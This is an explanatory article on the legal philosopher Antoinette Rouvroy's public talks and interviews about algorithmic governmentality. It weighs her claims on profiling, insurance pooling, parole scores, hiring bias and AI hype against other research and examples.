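# Antoinette Rouvroy's public lectures and interviews on algorithms and power

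## Who is Antoinette Rouvroy, and where has she spoken in public?

Antoinette Rouvroy is a Belgian legal philosopher at the University of Namur. For more than a decade she has argued, in French and in English, that the statistical processing of data is taking over work that societies used to do through law and politics. She calls this "algorithmic governmentality", an idea she developed with the philosopher Thomas Berns. She has often explained it outside academic papers, at museums and arts festivals, in press interviews and on Belgian public broadcasting.

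### From genetics to data

Rouvroy worked on genetics before she turned to algorithms. She studied law in Belgium and then earned a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence, awarded on 6 March 2006, according to the University of Namur's research portal. Her thesis became the book *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance*. According to the biography in the University of Namur's *Antoinette Rouvroy*, she examined how an exaggerated belief in the predictive power of genes and a neoliberal style of government shape each other. Neoliberal government, roughly, treats people as competitors who are each responsible for their own risks.

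She explained the next step in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* ("Algorithmic government, or the art of not changing the world", 2016). She had started by looking at how genetic tests might affect equal opportunity in the job and insurance markets. Then she noticed that new statistical methods were also using digital data to sort people by what they were likely to do. The two subjects are closely related, because an insurer can use either a gene test or a shopping record to make a forecast about a customer and set a price.

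Since 2008 Rouvroy has held a research post from the FNRS, the Belgian national fund for scientific research, at Namur's centre for information, law and society. She and Berns led a funded project on algorithmic governmentality from 2013 to 2017. She has also sat on the foresight committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, since 2012. On 28 January 2016 she joined a new six-member ethics group reporting to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, alongside the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Jaron Lanier. She has also served as an expert for the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. A Council of Europe biography lists her CNIL work among the influences that turned her research towards technology as a source of norms.

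### The vocabulary

Governmentality is a term the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used for the ways of knowing and acting that steer people's conduct. These extend well beyond the state and can include a school timetable or a hospital chart. In the 2016 interview, Rouvroy divided the concept into three parts: what counts as knowledge, how power operates, and what sort of person results. Foucault had described sovereigns who could kill or let live, institutions that trained people to internalize norms, and a later "biopower" that managed the life of whole populations. Rouvroy places algorithmic governmentality after these but does not claim that it has fully replaced them.

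Big data usually means data sets too large, fast-moving and varied for older methods of analysis. They include public administrations' records and traces from social networks, satellite positioning and connected objects. In a 2014 talk, later published in *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015), Rouvroy offered a definition meant to make the term sound less triumphant. She said big data begins at the point where speed, quantity and complexity prevent people from understanding things through their causes, as is the modern habit. Past that point, people settle for more or less forecasting what will happen.

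Machine learning is one way of making such forecasts. A programmer supplies examples, and the program adjusts itself until it finds patterns that fit them. Given a bank's old loans, it may find that customers from certain districts who use certain shops default more often, without anyone knowing why. That pattern is a profile, a statistical link between traits or behaviours and a likely outcome. The bank then applies it to anyone who matches. Athanasiadou, Klumbytė and Rouvroy (2022) write in *Re-Imagining a 'We' Beyond the Gathering of Reductions* that no one fits a profile completely and no profile is about one person only. The match still changes what a person can get, so the bank may refuse a careful borrower a loan, or charge them more, because strangers who fit the same profile defaulted.

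Algorithmic governmentality means governing the social world through the automated processing of large data sets instead of through law, politics and social norms. It works by arranging people's surroundings and options in advance, and by prompting them with alerts, more than by setting rules they could understand, dispute or break.

Rouvroy's own descriptions of algorithmic governmentality vary in strength. In the Green European Journal's *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, she described a government based on data processing "rather than on politics, law, and social norms". The biography in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Faculty Colloquium* (2024) more mildly describes a mode of ordering that "no longer relies so much on law or norms". The milder version is easier to defend because courts and parliaments still function.

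### Universities and public institutions

Most of Rouvroy's main interviews survive as full texts and several of her talks as video, but many of her academic lectures survive only as an abstract or a title.

The best-documented talk took place at the Centre Pompidou in Paris on 7 October 2014, in a seminar on digital studies run by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who was then writing a book on the automated production and use of data. The journal *Socio* printed her talk and the first part of the debate the following year, and the text still reads like speech. Twice within a page or so she admits to caricaturing a little. She tries out a phrase for the unrealised projects of the past, calls it clumsy and adds that she has not settled on a term. The title, "the digital regime of truth", was someone else's, and she spent part of the talk disputing it. She was still working out her ideas,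 which is much less visible in her edited interviews.

On 26 February 2019, Rouvroy had a half-hour slot in a symposium on work in the twenty-first century at the Collège de France, a Paris institution that opens its lectures to the public. The chair of the legal scholar Alain Supiot hosted the symposium. The programme in the Collège's *Reflections on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists her between Stiegler and Giuseppe Longo, who spoke on thinking and calculation. Supiot noted in his annual summary that the symposium is available on video, but the Collège offers only the title of her talk in writing.

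Rouvroy gave a colloquium for the Erasmus School of Philosophy on the evening of 6 May 2024, at Het Nieuwe Instituut in Rotterdam. The school asks its speakers for talks accessible to all philosophers, including students, but Rouvroy's abstract is difficult. It introduces "algorithmic realism", her later term for taking the digital record to be reality itself, and draws on François Laruelle, Fred Moten and Stiegler within a few lines. The abstract is a poor guide to how she spoke that evening, because speakers often address a different audience in writing than in person.

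Digital Milieu's *Algorithmic Governmentality* (2014), for a seminar in Lüneburg on 1 September of that year, and the University of Copenhagen's *Contestability in the Big Data era* also provide only abstracts. The University of Namur's *Homo numericus* (2022) gives only the title, date and place of a talk at a British workshop on 4 May 2022. The university also lists an invited talk on 11 February 2026 about digitalisation, uncertainty and the regulation of the unknown, again without a text. Such entries show that Rouvroy spoke and on what announced subject, but not what she argued.

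### Museums and festivals

Arts organisations took an early interest in Rouvroy's work. On 8 November 2013 she spoke in Amsterdam at Society of the Query, a conference on search engines by the Institute of Network Cultures. Two short written records of the talk survive. Foucault News' *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique* (2014) reproduced her abstract, in which she argued that fixed benchmarks give way to an "immanent normativity evolving in real time", meaning standards that shift with the data instead of being set independently of it. A blogger for the institute, signing as philip (2013), reported a much plainer opening in *Algorithmic governmentality and the end(s) of critique*. He wrote that she began by contrasting academic knowledge, which has to get through criticism and peer review, with algorithmic knowledge, which concentrates on prediction. This suggests that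 she simplified her argument for a live audience, though one blog post is thin evidence.

Rouvroy joined a panel called "All Watched Over by Algorithms" on 29 January 2015 at transmediale, a festival of art and digital culture in Berlin. transmediale's *Presentation by Antoinette Rouvroy* (2015) lists the other speakers as the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, with Felix Stalder as moderator. The ZKM arts centre in Karlsruhe lists separate videos of her presentation (23 minutes and 43 seconds) and the discussion (nearly 32 minutes).

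The CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, held a comparable session on 22 November 2023. The CCCB's *Artificial governance* (2023) describes it as a conversation about how algorithmic classification, vision and modelling affect the ways societies govern themselves, with Fabian Offert, Till Straube, Marta Galceran and Ulises Cortés also taking part. This session is also available as a video without a transcript. At both events Rouvroy was one of several speakers and had far less time to speak than at Stiegler's seminar.

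### Press and broadcasting

The French journalist Pierre Alonso interviewed Rouvroy for the magazine *Article XI* in a piece dated 22 January 2015. The free-software association April (2015) flagged the interview, which was meant to clarify a subject that the magazine's editors thought people had barely begun to consider. Her subject became news that spring, when France was debating an intelligence bill that would bring algorithms into state surveillance.

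Her interview with the news site Mediapart appeared on 25 May and survives in full. In *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prédiction mais d'intervention »*, Hourdeaux (2015) asked her practical questions, such as what predictive algorithms are for, how accurate they are, and what would protect citizens better. He put her formal definition, with its "infra-personal" signals, in his introduction and left her answers fairly free of such language. Her answers are brisk and at one point slangy, when she says she expects the whole arrangement to "se casser la gueule" (fall flat on its face) because the physical world will catch up with it.

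The *Green European Journal*, a magazine of green politics, published its interview with Rouvroy on 27 March 2020. In response to its questions, she discussed the EU's data protection law and the policy tools available to Brussels, subjects her lecture abstracts rarely mention. She addressed statisticians in *BigData*, an interview in the journal *Statistique et Société*. The Namur list also has an entry dated 23 November 2022 for an edition of *Déclic – Le Tournant*, a programme on RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster. The programme asked whether social networks will destroy democracy, but the list does not record her answer.

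### Interviews rewritten for print

Several of these texts are less spontaneous than their question-and-answer form suggests. In February 2016, Quentin Noirfalisse interviewed Rouvroy for a mass-market newspaper, which never ran the interview. In her first footnote to the published version, she attributes this to an incompatibility of tone. She revised and expanded the text, rephrased some of his questions, and published it in the Belgian magazine *La Revue nouvelle*. It includes plain examples, such as a smartphone app that finds potholes, but also long extracts from Gilles Deleuze on Samuel Beckett and Foucault on the birth of clinical medicine, which she would not have recited to a reporter. Readers can't tell which sentences date from the original interview. The text is therefore good evidence of her considered views but weak evidence of how she talks to a general readership, although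 the newspaper's decision suggests that her tone did not suit its readers.

The Green European Journal interview went through something similar. In December 2020, a Brazilian philosophy journal published it in Portuguese as *Governamentalidade Algorítmica e a Morte da Política* (Rouvroy, 2020), which Rouvroy had revised and expanded. The opening definition changed from "the idea of a government" to the more cautious "the hypothesis of a government", and the new passages include some on Jacques Rancière and Giorgio Agamben. Two of the magazine's original questions now appear as part of her answers, so someone who read only the Portuguese version would credit her with the interviewer's remark that neoliberalism has made everything calculable.

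The most unusual setting for an interview with Rouvroy was a text chat on Discord, a platform popular with gamers. Lila Athanasiadou, a lecturer in Rotterdam, and Goda Klumbytė, who researches machine learning in Kassel, interviewed her there for *Footprint*, an architecture journal in Delft. They stopped after two hours with questions left over, and Rouvroy apologised for her English and her long replies. She then expanded the chat for the Spring/Summer 2022 issue. The published version keeps the emojis and applause, but it also has forty notes and block quotations from Jacques Derrida, in answers that were not typed in real time. Athanasiadou and colleagues disclose the rewriting at the top. The extra room let Rouvroy set out proposals at greater length than Mediapart had allowed.

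### How far the texts have travelled

*The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), an English translation of the Pompidou talk, appeared in the journal *La Deleuziana* on 14 November 2016. The University of Bari's website also carries it, with the same English abstract. Rouvroy's Brazilian translators introduced her as one of the world's main references on big data and algorithms. They had a reason to praise her, though they also knew her work from translating it.

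There is little evidence of her audience outside academic journals. During the debate over the French intelligence bill, the sociologist Antonio Casilli recommended her interview with Rue89, a news site of the *Nouvel Observateur*, to an Italian mailing list, and suggested that subscribers who didn't read French use a dictionary or Google Translate. *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics* (2020) has been downloaded 280 times from Namur's repository, but that figure excludes people who read it on the magazine's own site. Neither transmediale nor the CCCB gives viewing figures with its recording. She clearly has readers in several countries and languages, most visibly through universities and digital-rights circles, but no available figure shows how many people she has reached beyond those groups.

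## How does she say algorithms exercise power?

Rouvroy's account has four steps. Organisations collect data, programs find correlations in them, the correlations become profiles, and someone uses a profile to act on people or their surroundings before anything has happened. The first three steps are routine data analysis. Rouvroy thinks acting in advance is a new kind of power, and this claim is the part of her account most open to dispute.

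### From stored data to action

Most organisations keep data by default. In her interview with Athanasiadou and colleagues, Rouvroy explains that storage has become cheaper than sorting or deleting, so nobody has to decide that a record is worth keeping. The records also lose their context. A shop's till might register two bottles of wine at nine in the evening, but not whether the buyer was giving a party or drinking alone. In the Pompidou talk that Rouvroy and Stiegler published, she calls the cleaning of data a "purification" that removes their connection to individual lives. She borrows Umberto Eco's definition of a signal as an element that means nothing in itself, which is why a machine can calculate with it.

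Statisticians traditionally start with a hypothesis and with categories such as age or occupation. Rouvroy told the Green European Journal that with big data, the idea is to get both from the data. In *Penser le sujet comme puissance*, the text of a talk, Rouvroy (2017) acknowledges that people still have to clean the data and decide how strong a correlation must be before it counts. Otherwise the program finds patterns in noise, much as people see creatures in clouds.

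In the 2016 interview, Rouvroy gave loans as one example of profiling. She stressed that the lender ignores an applicant's job, finances and family and looks instead at the habits the applicant shares with bad payers. She said default then looks almost like an infection that people catch from those around them. In *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* ("The new statistical power"), Rouvroy and Berns (2010) noted that organisations benefit from profiling because they no longer have to assess each person's merits, needs or risks individually.

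Someone then acts on the forecast. The lender refuses the loan, a shop sends an alert, or a website changes what it shows. At the Pompidou, Rouvroy gave the example of an Amazon patent for dispatching goods before the customer had finished ordering them. She told the Green European Journal that such methods modify people's surroundings "so that behaviours are no longer obligatory but necessary". For example, a speed limit makes slow driving obligatory, but slow driving becomes necessary only when the car cannot exceed the limit.

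### Law, discipline and preemption

Rouvroy thinks it is essential to law that people can break a rule and then defend themselves or challenge the rule in court. In the Pompidou talk (printed in full in Rouvroy and Stiegler), she said that a legal ban leaves people able to disobey, and that disobedience gives courts occasion to interpret the rule. A driver who breaks a speed limit, for example, can tell a judge that there was an emergency or that the limit is unlawful. If the car can't exceed the limit, nobody breaks the rule and no court hears an argument about it. Drivers may not even know the rule exists.

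Discipline, in Foucault's sense, trains people until they hold themselves to a norm without supervision. Rouvroy told Hourdeaux that algorithmic systems are not meant to reform anyone. Instead, the norm follows behaviour, because people's data keep changing the profiles. At the Pompidou she reversed Foucault's formula, saying that the aim is now to make norms docile to bodies rather than bodies docile to a norm. For instance, if an insurer scored each driver against all the other drivers that month, there would be no fixed standard of good driving to learn or contest.

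She calls this way of acting preemption and distinguishes it from prevention, which works on causes. Preemption changes the informational or physical environment so that something can or cannot happen. For example, someone who wanted to prevent loan defaults might ask why people in one district fall behind, and find that their wages are irregular. A bank that preempts the defaults refuses the loans and leaves the wages as irregular as before.

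This helps to explain her phrase about reducing the possible to the probable. The probable is what someone can calculate from past cases. The possible also includes the borrower with a bad profile who would have repaid every instalment, but who never gets the chance because the bank refuses the loan. In 2016 Rouvroy said that such systems neutralise uncertainty rather than eradicate it. Surprising things still happen, but the organisation has arranged for them not to affect it.

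The same reasoning led to her best-known remark to Mediapart, that predictive algorithms are a system of intervention and not of prediction. Hourdeaux had asked how accurate they were, and she replied that this was not the real question. Her example was the French intelligence bill. Terrorist attacks are very rare, so a program has few examples to learn from. The police also want to stop people before they act, so nobody can find out afterwards which suspects were harmless. People who know they are under surveillance also start to conform.

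Her point about missing evidence is good and applies well beyond policing. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. But she went further and told Mediapart that the validity of the forecast hardly matters, which is too strong. The bank sees which of its borrowers default, and it loses money if its profiles are poor. Accuracy also matters a great deal to the applicants the bank wrongly refuses.

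### The exchange with Stiegler

Rouvroy gave the most complete spoken version of this argument at the Pompidou. She said that algorithmic governmentality gets round three sources of uncertainty: subjectivity, selectivity and virtuality. Subjectivity covers human judgement, such as a customs officer's hunch about a traveller. European research projects hoped to replace such judgement with automatic detection. Selectivity is the choice of what to record, which seems to vanish when a system records everything. Virtuality, a term she took from Gilles Deleuze, means what a person could do or become but has not. She also said that the record leaves out the unrealised projects of the past, the future, and human responses such as pity.

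In the discussion published with the talk, Stiegler praised Rouvroy's description but disagreed about what followed from it. He thought the system irrational and bound to destroy itself, partly because automation would eliminate the wages that people need to buy its products. He also rejected any ban on big data. His institute was building tools that would let people interpret digital material, and he wanted automatic systems that users could interrupt and redirect.

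Stiegler also objected to Rouvroy's list of things that escape the record. Everything can be digitised, he said, and the useful question is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He drew on Immanuel Kant's distinction between understanding, which analyses experience, and reason, which decides what to do about it, to argue that a machine might take over understanding without being capable of reason. He was mainly arguing against a 2008 article in which the journalist Chris Anderson claimed that correlations had made theory unnecessary. A judge knows that this is wrong, Stiegler said, because law is a promise about how the world should be, and no collection of facts can supply that.

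Rouvroy accepted both distinctions. She still maintained that the body matters, because people feel empathy as a result of suffering, falling ill and dying, none of which is fully predictable. But she conceded that big data and profiling are symptoms of the shift she describes, not its ultimate cause. She blamed a kind of intellectual laziness, and said that "governance" had already taught officials to quantify instead of deciding. If so, algorithms have made an older habit easier to practice and harder to see, and removing them would not by itself restore political decision-making.

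### Does insurance stop sharing risk?

Rouvroy has used life insurance as an example in at least four talks and interviews. At the Pompidou, she asked her audience to imagine insurers searching online forums for people who wanted help with domestic violence. The insurers would treat a victim as almost dead already and refuse to cover her. In Hourdeaux's interview, the victim's premium would rise sharply. In *Critique éthique de l'algorithme*, an interview with the marketing magazine *L'ADN*, Rouvroy (2015) granted that excluding such a person makes economic sense but called it unacceptable, because objectivity and justice are different things. She gave no case of an insurer that had done this.

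She told the Green European Journal that the insurance world "with its pooling of risk, dies", a conclusion much broader than the example. In what she calls an actuarial society, people share the cost of bad luck through an insurance pool or the state, whereas in a "post-actuarial" society insurers use data to assign each person a "real cost" in advance.

Some invented numbers show how much of this follows. Suppose 1,000 people each have €100,000 of life insurance and 10 of them die within the year. To cover the claims, each person pays €1,000, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. Now suppose a profile labels 100 of them high-risk, and five of the ten deaths are in that group.

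| Invented example | People | Deaths | Paid out | Premium per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool for everyone | 1,000 | 10 | €1,000,000 | €1,000 |
| People the profile marks | 100 | 5 | €500,000 | €5,000 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 5 | €500,000 | about €556 |

The people with the profile now pay five times as much as before and nine times as much as everyone else, yet 95 of the 100 survive the year. The insurer charges each of them for a danger that most of them escape, which is close to what troubles Rouvroy.

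But the people in each group still share risk. The 95 survivors pay most of the money that goes to the families of the five who die, just as the 895 survivors do in the other group. The less risky group, however, no longer subsidises the riskier one. In the single pool, the 100 riskier people paid in €100,000 and their families received €500,000, so everyone else contributed the other €400,000. Cevolini and Esposito (2025), in *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, use Lehtonen and Liukko's names for the two arrangements. It is "chance solidarity" when people pay according to their own risk, and "subsidising risk solidarity" when they pay equal premiums whatever their risk. In this example, profiling ends the second kind of solidarity but not the first.

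Pooling would end completely only if the insurer knew who was going to die. It would then have to charge those ten people €100,000 each for €100,000 of cover, and nobody else would need a policy. Cevolini and Esposito also argue that an insurer wants better forecasts but that perfect ones would put it out of business.

The European University Institute's *The Social Consequences of Algorithmic Forecasting* (2022), a memo on a research project called PREDICT, listed the break-up of shared insurance pools as a possible consequence. Insurers could identify high-risk clients and raise their prices or turn them away. Cevolini and Esposito, in a study that was also part of PREDICT, examined what companies were doing. They held 20 interviews between 2020 and 2024, 12 of them with people at private insurers, public sickness funds and software firms, and analysed data from an insurer that tracks its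 customers' driving.

They found that insurers still set premiums mainly from traditional statistical variables such as age and residence. Data on how people drive or exercise go into a separate score, which can earn a customer a voucher, a discount or cash back. A low score usually brings no penalty, although some countries allow insurers to use it to set the price. One software provider called the approach "all carrot and no stick". Insurers were reluctant to change methods that work, and a penalty could make customers feel spied on.

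Cevolini and Esposito count Barry and Charpentier's *Personalization as a promise* (2020), a study centred on motor insurance, among the work showing that personalization is less disruptive than expected. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance* (2025), Charpentier and Vamparys still saw a significant gap between the predicted upheaval and what insurers do. They identified eight obstacles, including the collective nature of insurance, customers' dislike of connected devices, and the difficulty of explaining an individual price. In their subtitle, they ask whether this is failure or "delayed ignition", and the answer remains uncertain.

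So Rouvroy described something as already accomplished when it mostly had not happened by 2025, but her worry has some basis. A discount for some customers can amount to a surcharge for the rest if premiums fund it. Cevolini and Esposito also expect tracking to make people less willing to share costs. Among 45-year-old men in Milan, those who exercise may come to resent paying for those who never do. Rouvroy does not object to all individual pricing. She told the Green European Journal that adjusting premiums to how someone drives can be positive, but that using their supermarket purchases is "highly problematic".

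The insurers' experiments also don't fit her idea of preemption well. According to Cevolini and Esposito, companies look for behaviour that causes losses, such as using a phone while driving, and send the customer advice about it through an app. This is prevention by her own definition, and customers can understand the advice and ignore it.

### The bypassed subject

In philosophy, a subject is roughly a person who can think, want things and answer for what they do. Rouvroy believes that people become subjects gradually, by explaining their motives to themselves and others. In 2016 she argued that profiling interrupts this process. A system reacts to signals that people mostly give off without intending to, and serves an impulse before they have turned it into a wish, which she sums up by saying that our desires now precede us.

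Law, by contrast, presupposes people who can understand a rule and choose whether to follow it. Rouvroy doesn't think people are that rational. In the 2017 text she calls the autonomous individual a fiction that the law needs, and says the subject's power lies instead in the ability to hold back from what one is capable of doing. A profile doesn't account for this ability. It records what people like you have done, and the organisation that uses it treats you as though you had done it too.

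Her most everyday example is buying a plane ticket. She has to be in Pisa the day after tomorrow. One airline offers a seat for €100 and another charges €110, so she goes back to the first and finds that its price has risen to €105. She assumes that seats are selling fast and books by reflex, but she says the airline has actually worked out that she is short of time. She offers no evidence that airlines were doing this, and the story doesn't quite support her point. The airline exploits the traveller's hurry, but she already wanted to go to Pisa, and had typed that in, before any website responded.

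Not all algorithmic influence bypasses people's understanding. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested how well seven language models from four companies could sway political views. In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

A language model has to persuade people with words, which they can weigh and reject, whereas the power Rouvroy describes does not depend on understanding. But the comparison was with advertisements, so it cannot show whether hidden steering is weaker or stronger than open argument.

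The experiments also don't test much of Rouvroy's claim, because they dealt with political views. She is more concerned with the order in which a site lists products, the price it displays and whether a person can get a service. A ranking can change what someone buys without changing their beliefs. A refused insurance application affects the applicant even if they see exactly what has happened and object to it. She also doesn't claim that the steering always works. In *L'ADN*, Rouvroy said that people always escape and that she did not expect them to become remote-controlled robots.

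### Who decides when an official follows a score?

Rouvroy makes a similar argument about the people in charge. She told Hourdeaux that some algorithms only issue an alert, some recommend a course of action, and some come close to replacing the human decision. Many systems mix these functions. Her main example was parole. She said officials in the United States and Belgium sometimes used scores predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend. An official who releases a prisoner against the algorithm's advice takes an enormous personal risk, because if the prisoner commits another crime, everyone will know the official had a warning.

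Rouvroy said the score's force depends on social, legal and hierarchical conditions, not on the technology. The same score would put less pressure on an official whose superiors expected disagreement.

Rouvroy told Mediapart that to decide is to settle something under uncertainty, and that following a recommendation does not count. In 2016 she said that someone who relies on an automated recommendation merely obeys a calculation, and that responsibility disappears for both those who govern and those they govern. Politicians can benefit from this, because if the data appear to define who is dangerous or deserving, nobody in office has to defend the definition.

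Rouvroy's claim that anyone who follows a score has not decided is true only because she defines deciding as settling what no calculation can settle. Whether officials surrender their judgement is a factual question, and she gives no figures on how often they depart from the scores they receive. An official might read the file, form a view and find that the score agrees with it.

Her account of justice offers a better test. She said in the same interview that a decision is just when the person who makes it can give reasons for it and stand by them in the particular case. By that standard, a parole officer's refusal is just if the officer can explain it without mentioning the score, but not if the officer can only point to the score, even if the score turns out to be right.

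## What does she say about big data and AI hype?

In 2016 an interviewer suggested to Rouvroy that algorithms are changing the world. She answered that they don't change it at all, and that believing they do is magical thinking. She said algorithms have programmers but no political programme. They optimise the existing state of affairs, fair or not, which explains her title, "the art of not changing the world".

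The apparent conflict with her account of power, in which organisations rearrange people's surroundings before those people act, disappears if "the world" means who ends up with what. A bank could rebuild its whole lending business around profiles and still lend to the same districts. She told the Green European Journal that optimisation keeps things "as favourable as possible to certain stakeholders".

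### Hiring from past success

Her main example is hiring. Men hold most of the highly paid jobs, and she attributes this to prejudice against women. If a company trains a program on the records of its best-paid staff and asks it to find similar applicants, the program will favour men, and managers may mistake its ranking for an objective finding. Deleting the gender column doesn't solve this, because the program can pick up much the same difference from an unbroken career or a list of hobbies. Rouvroy argues that people can contest an explicit category such as gender or religion, but that profiling replaces such categories with hidden ones. A rejected applicant may never learn which detail on her CV counted against her.

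Rouvroy named no company, but Reuters reported a real case two years later, in October 2018. Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". It had trained the program on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The bias arose much as Rouvroy had described, but Amazon's own staff noticed it. She had said that relying on correlations makes prejudice invisible and impossible to challenge.

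She also said that this kind of reasoning condemns us to conservatism, but that claim is too general. The same company could use its records to find out where women drop out of promotion rounds, or could give the program a different target. Her later remarks allow for this. In 2022 she told Athanasiadou and colleagues that only its objective function, the quantity it is set to maximise or minimise, restrains a learning algorithm's "automatic curiosity". That function reflects the interests the algorithm serves. If so, much of the conservatism comes from whoever chose that target when others were possible.

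### Why data are never simply "given"

Rouvroy says that data are never "given", a play on the French word for data, *données*, which also means "given". At best, she says, they are a passive transcription of facts, which themselves depend on social norms and on who has power over whom. Her objection applies even to accurate data, such as a correct payroll record of women earning less, because justice requires people to ask what produced the facts and to change those conditions if they are unjust.

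Data can also be incomplete, because sensors are unevenly spread and record only what happens around them. Her example was Street Bump, a smartphone app from the city of Boston. She said it used satellite positioning to detect when people swerved around a hole in the pavement, and the city sent a repairer when several people did. Residents of poor districts had fewer smartphones, so their pavements got fewer repairs.

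She got some details wrong. Street Bump was an app for drivers that used a phone's motion sensor to register the jolt when a car hit a pothole, and GPS to record the location. Her point about smartphones still applies. Suppose the city sends a crew once three phones have recorded the same pothole. This takes five passing cars on average if six in ten drivers run the app, but thirty if only one in ten does. Collecting more data in the same way would not close this gap.

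However, according to a White House review of big data published in May 2014, the city and the app's developers realised before the launch that the app could steer repairs towards richer neighbourhoods. They gave it first to the city's road inspectors, who cover all districts equally, and added the public's data afterwards. Rouvroy left this out when she told the story two years later. The story supports her view that people have to ask how data came about, but it is a poor example of officials failing to do so.

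She also thinks that demands for transparent algorithms tend to start in the wrong place, because the data are the first problem. Publishing Street Bump's code, for example, would not have shown how many drivers in each district owned a smartphone.

### The appeal of data

Rouvroy says people trust data, despite their partiality, because of a crisis of representation, meaning a general distrust of human descriptions of the world. In her view, any account by a politician, an expert or an institution now looks subjective, selective or ideological. Data seem to come straight from reality, and machines analyse them, so they appear to avoid human bias. Her evidence for this distrust is thin. She quotes the painter Luc Tuymans, who said that the notion of the "real" now rules everything, but cites no survey or history of public trust.

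Rouvroy gave another explanation to *L'ADN*, the marketing magazine. She said these systems attract governments because they save the time and effort of negotiating with people and hearing their side. This is easier to check than a claim about a change in the culture, because a researcher could find out whether an office held fewer hearings after it bought a scoring system.

In 2020 she traced the appeal of big data to the 1960s and 1970s, when people began to reject outside authority and resent being treated as members of a class or group. Big data seems to treat each person as unique. She acknowledged to the Green European Journal that algorithms can help people disprove their prejudices and that they give weight to things nobody had put into words. But she said there is no shared frame of reference in which people make sense of things together.

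### A milder message for statisticians

Rouvroy was more measured when she addressed statisticians in December 2014. She told them she did not oppose big data and expected it to produce surprising discoveries in astronomy, epidemiology, climate science and genetics, especially if researchers combined it with existing theory. But she compared the excitement of the time to a speculative bubble, and her worries were about organisations using the methods to intervene in people's lives.

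One of her examples was a European funding programme to help old people stay in their own homes. Designers responded with plans for flats full of sensors that would detect a fall, a missed pill or someone walking about at night. She did not doubt the designers' good intentions, but they had not considered that an old person might value privacy more than safety, and nobody had planned to ask.

She also defended the way statisticians work. To compare researchers in different fields, for instance, people must first agree on what counts as equivalent work, which they often debate at length. She accepted that such conventions can carry the prejudices of their time. But they are explicit, so anyone can challenge them, whereas a profile that emerges from the data has no agreed definition to dispute. She urged statisticians to adopt the new methods without giving up their professional rules.

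Rouvroy told the marketing magazine in 2015 that she did not start with a negative view and that some uses were positive. In 2022 she agreed with Athanasiadou and colleagues that large-scale computing can reveal regularities no individual could see, so she was not just being polite to her hosts. She says little about such benefits in the 2016 interview, and anyone who read only that one would think her more hostile to the technology than she is.

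### Cats, hammers and spades

By March 2020, public attention had moved from big data to artificial intelligence. Rouvroy told the Green European Journal that the best resistance was probably "to not be so fascinated" by AI. She recommended listening to specialists instead of the industry, and cited Yann LeCun, whom she called head of AI at Facebook, as saying that an AI will never be more intelligent than a cat. She said specialists also explain that AI cannot perceive context. She called AI only a source of information, no more helpful than a hammer or a spade.

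LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist, has often compared AI unfavourably with animals. In 2017 he told the technology site The Verge that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. But he was describing the systems of the time, and he has repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass humans, so the "never" does not fit his stated views. He was also an odd choice for someone contrasting specialists with industry, since he worked for one of its largest companies. Her advice has also become harder to follow because specialists disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, have since warned of grave dangers that he plays down.

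Her remarks are out of date as claims about what AI can do. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

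AI has also become much better at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It still fell short on more than half of the projects, but a system that couldn't take in context at all would not match professionals on two in five. Unlike a spade, it can also complete a commission by itself. A cat may still be better at getting around an unfamiliar kitchen, which is closer to what LeCun had in mind, but Rouvroy didn't limit her comparison to that kind of task.

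These results don't affect the second meaning of her comparison with tools. She said AI can draw interesting maps and help identify facts, but people have to make the facts matter. Even with a proof of VP ≠ VNP, people still have to decide how much public money should go to mathematics.

Her political point doesn't depend on AI being weak either. When she cited LeCun, she also said that politicians had taken up the industry's story and were using it "to abdicate their responsibility". A minister can use a bad system or a good one to avoid responsibility, and a good one probably works better because critics can't simply point to its mistakes. Rouvroy came close to saying this in 2022, when she told Athanasiadou and colleagues that people who assume automation must make decisions more rational stop asking what it is for, and so give up the chance to decide whether to use it. This argument is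 stronger than the one about cats because it doesn't become weaker each time a model improves.

### Algorithmic realism

In the same interview, Rouvroy named a belief she had been attacking since at least 2014. Algorithmic realism, or the "ideology of big data", holds that processing enough data gives direct and objective access to the world. She objected that "symbolic fiction" always structures reality. A banknote's value, for example, is real, but it exists only because people agree to treat the note as valuable, so a complete scan of the paper and ink would not reveal it.

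She asked for a "non-mesmerised critique" that separates the marketing of digital transformation from its physical reality. She said the digital economy, though it looks immaterial, relies on forced labour in electronics factories and on children in Congo mining coltan, a metal ore used in electronics. She still wanted to keep using the machines, which can show the world from unfamiliar angles. She called this "alien thinking", a phrase borrowed from the theorist Luciana Parisi, and wanted to protect it from companies that would use it only for profit.

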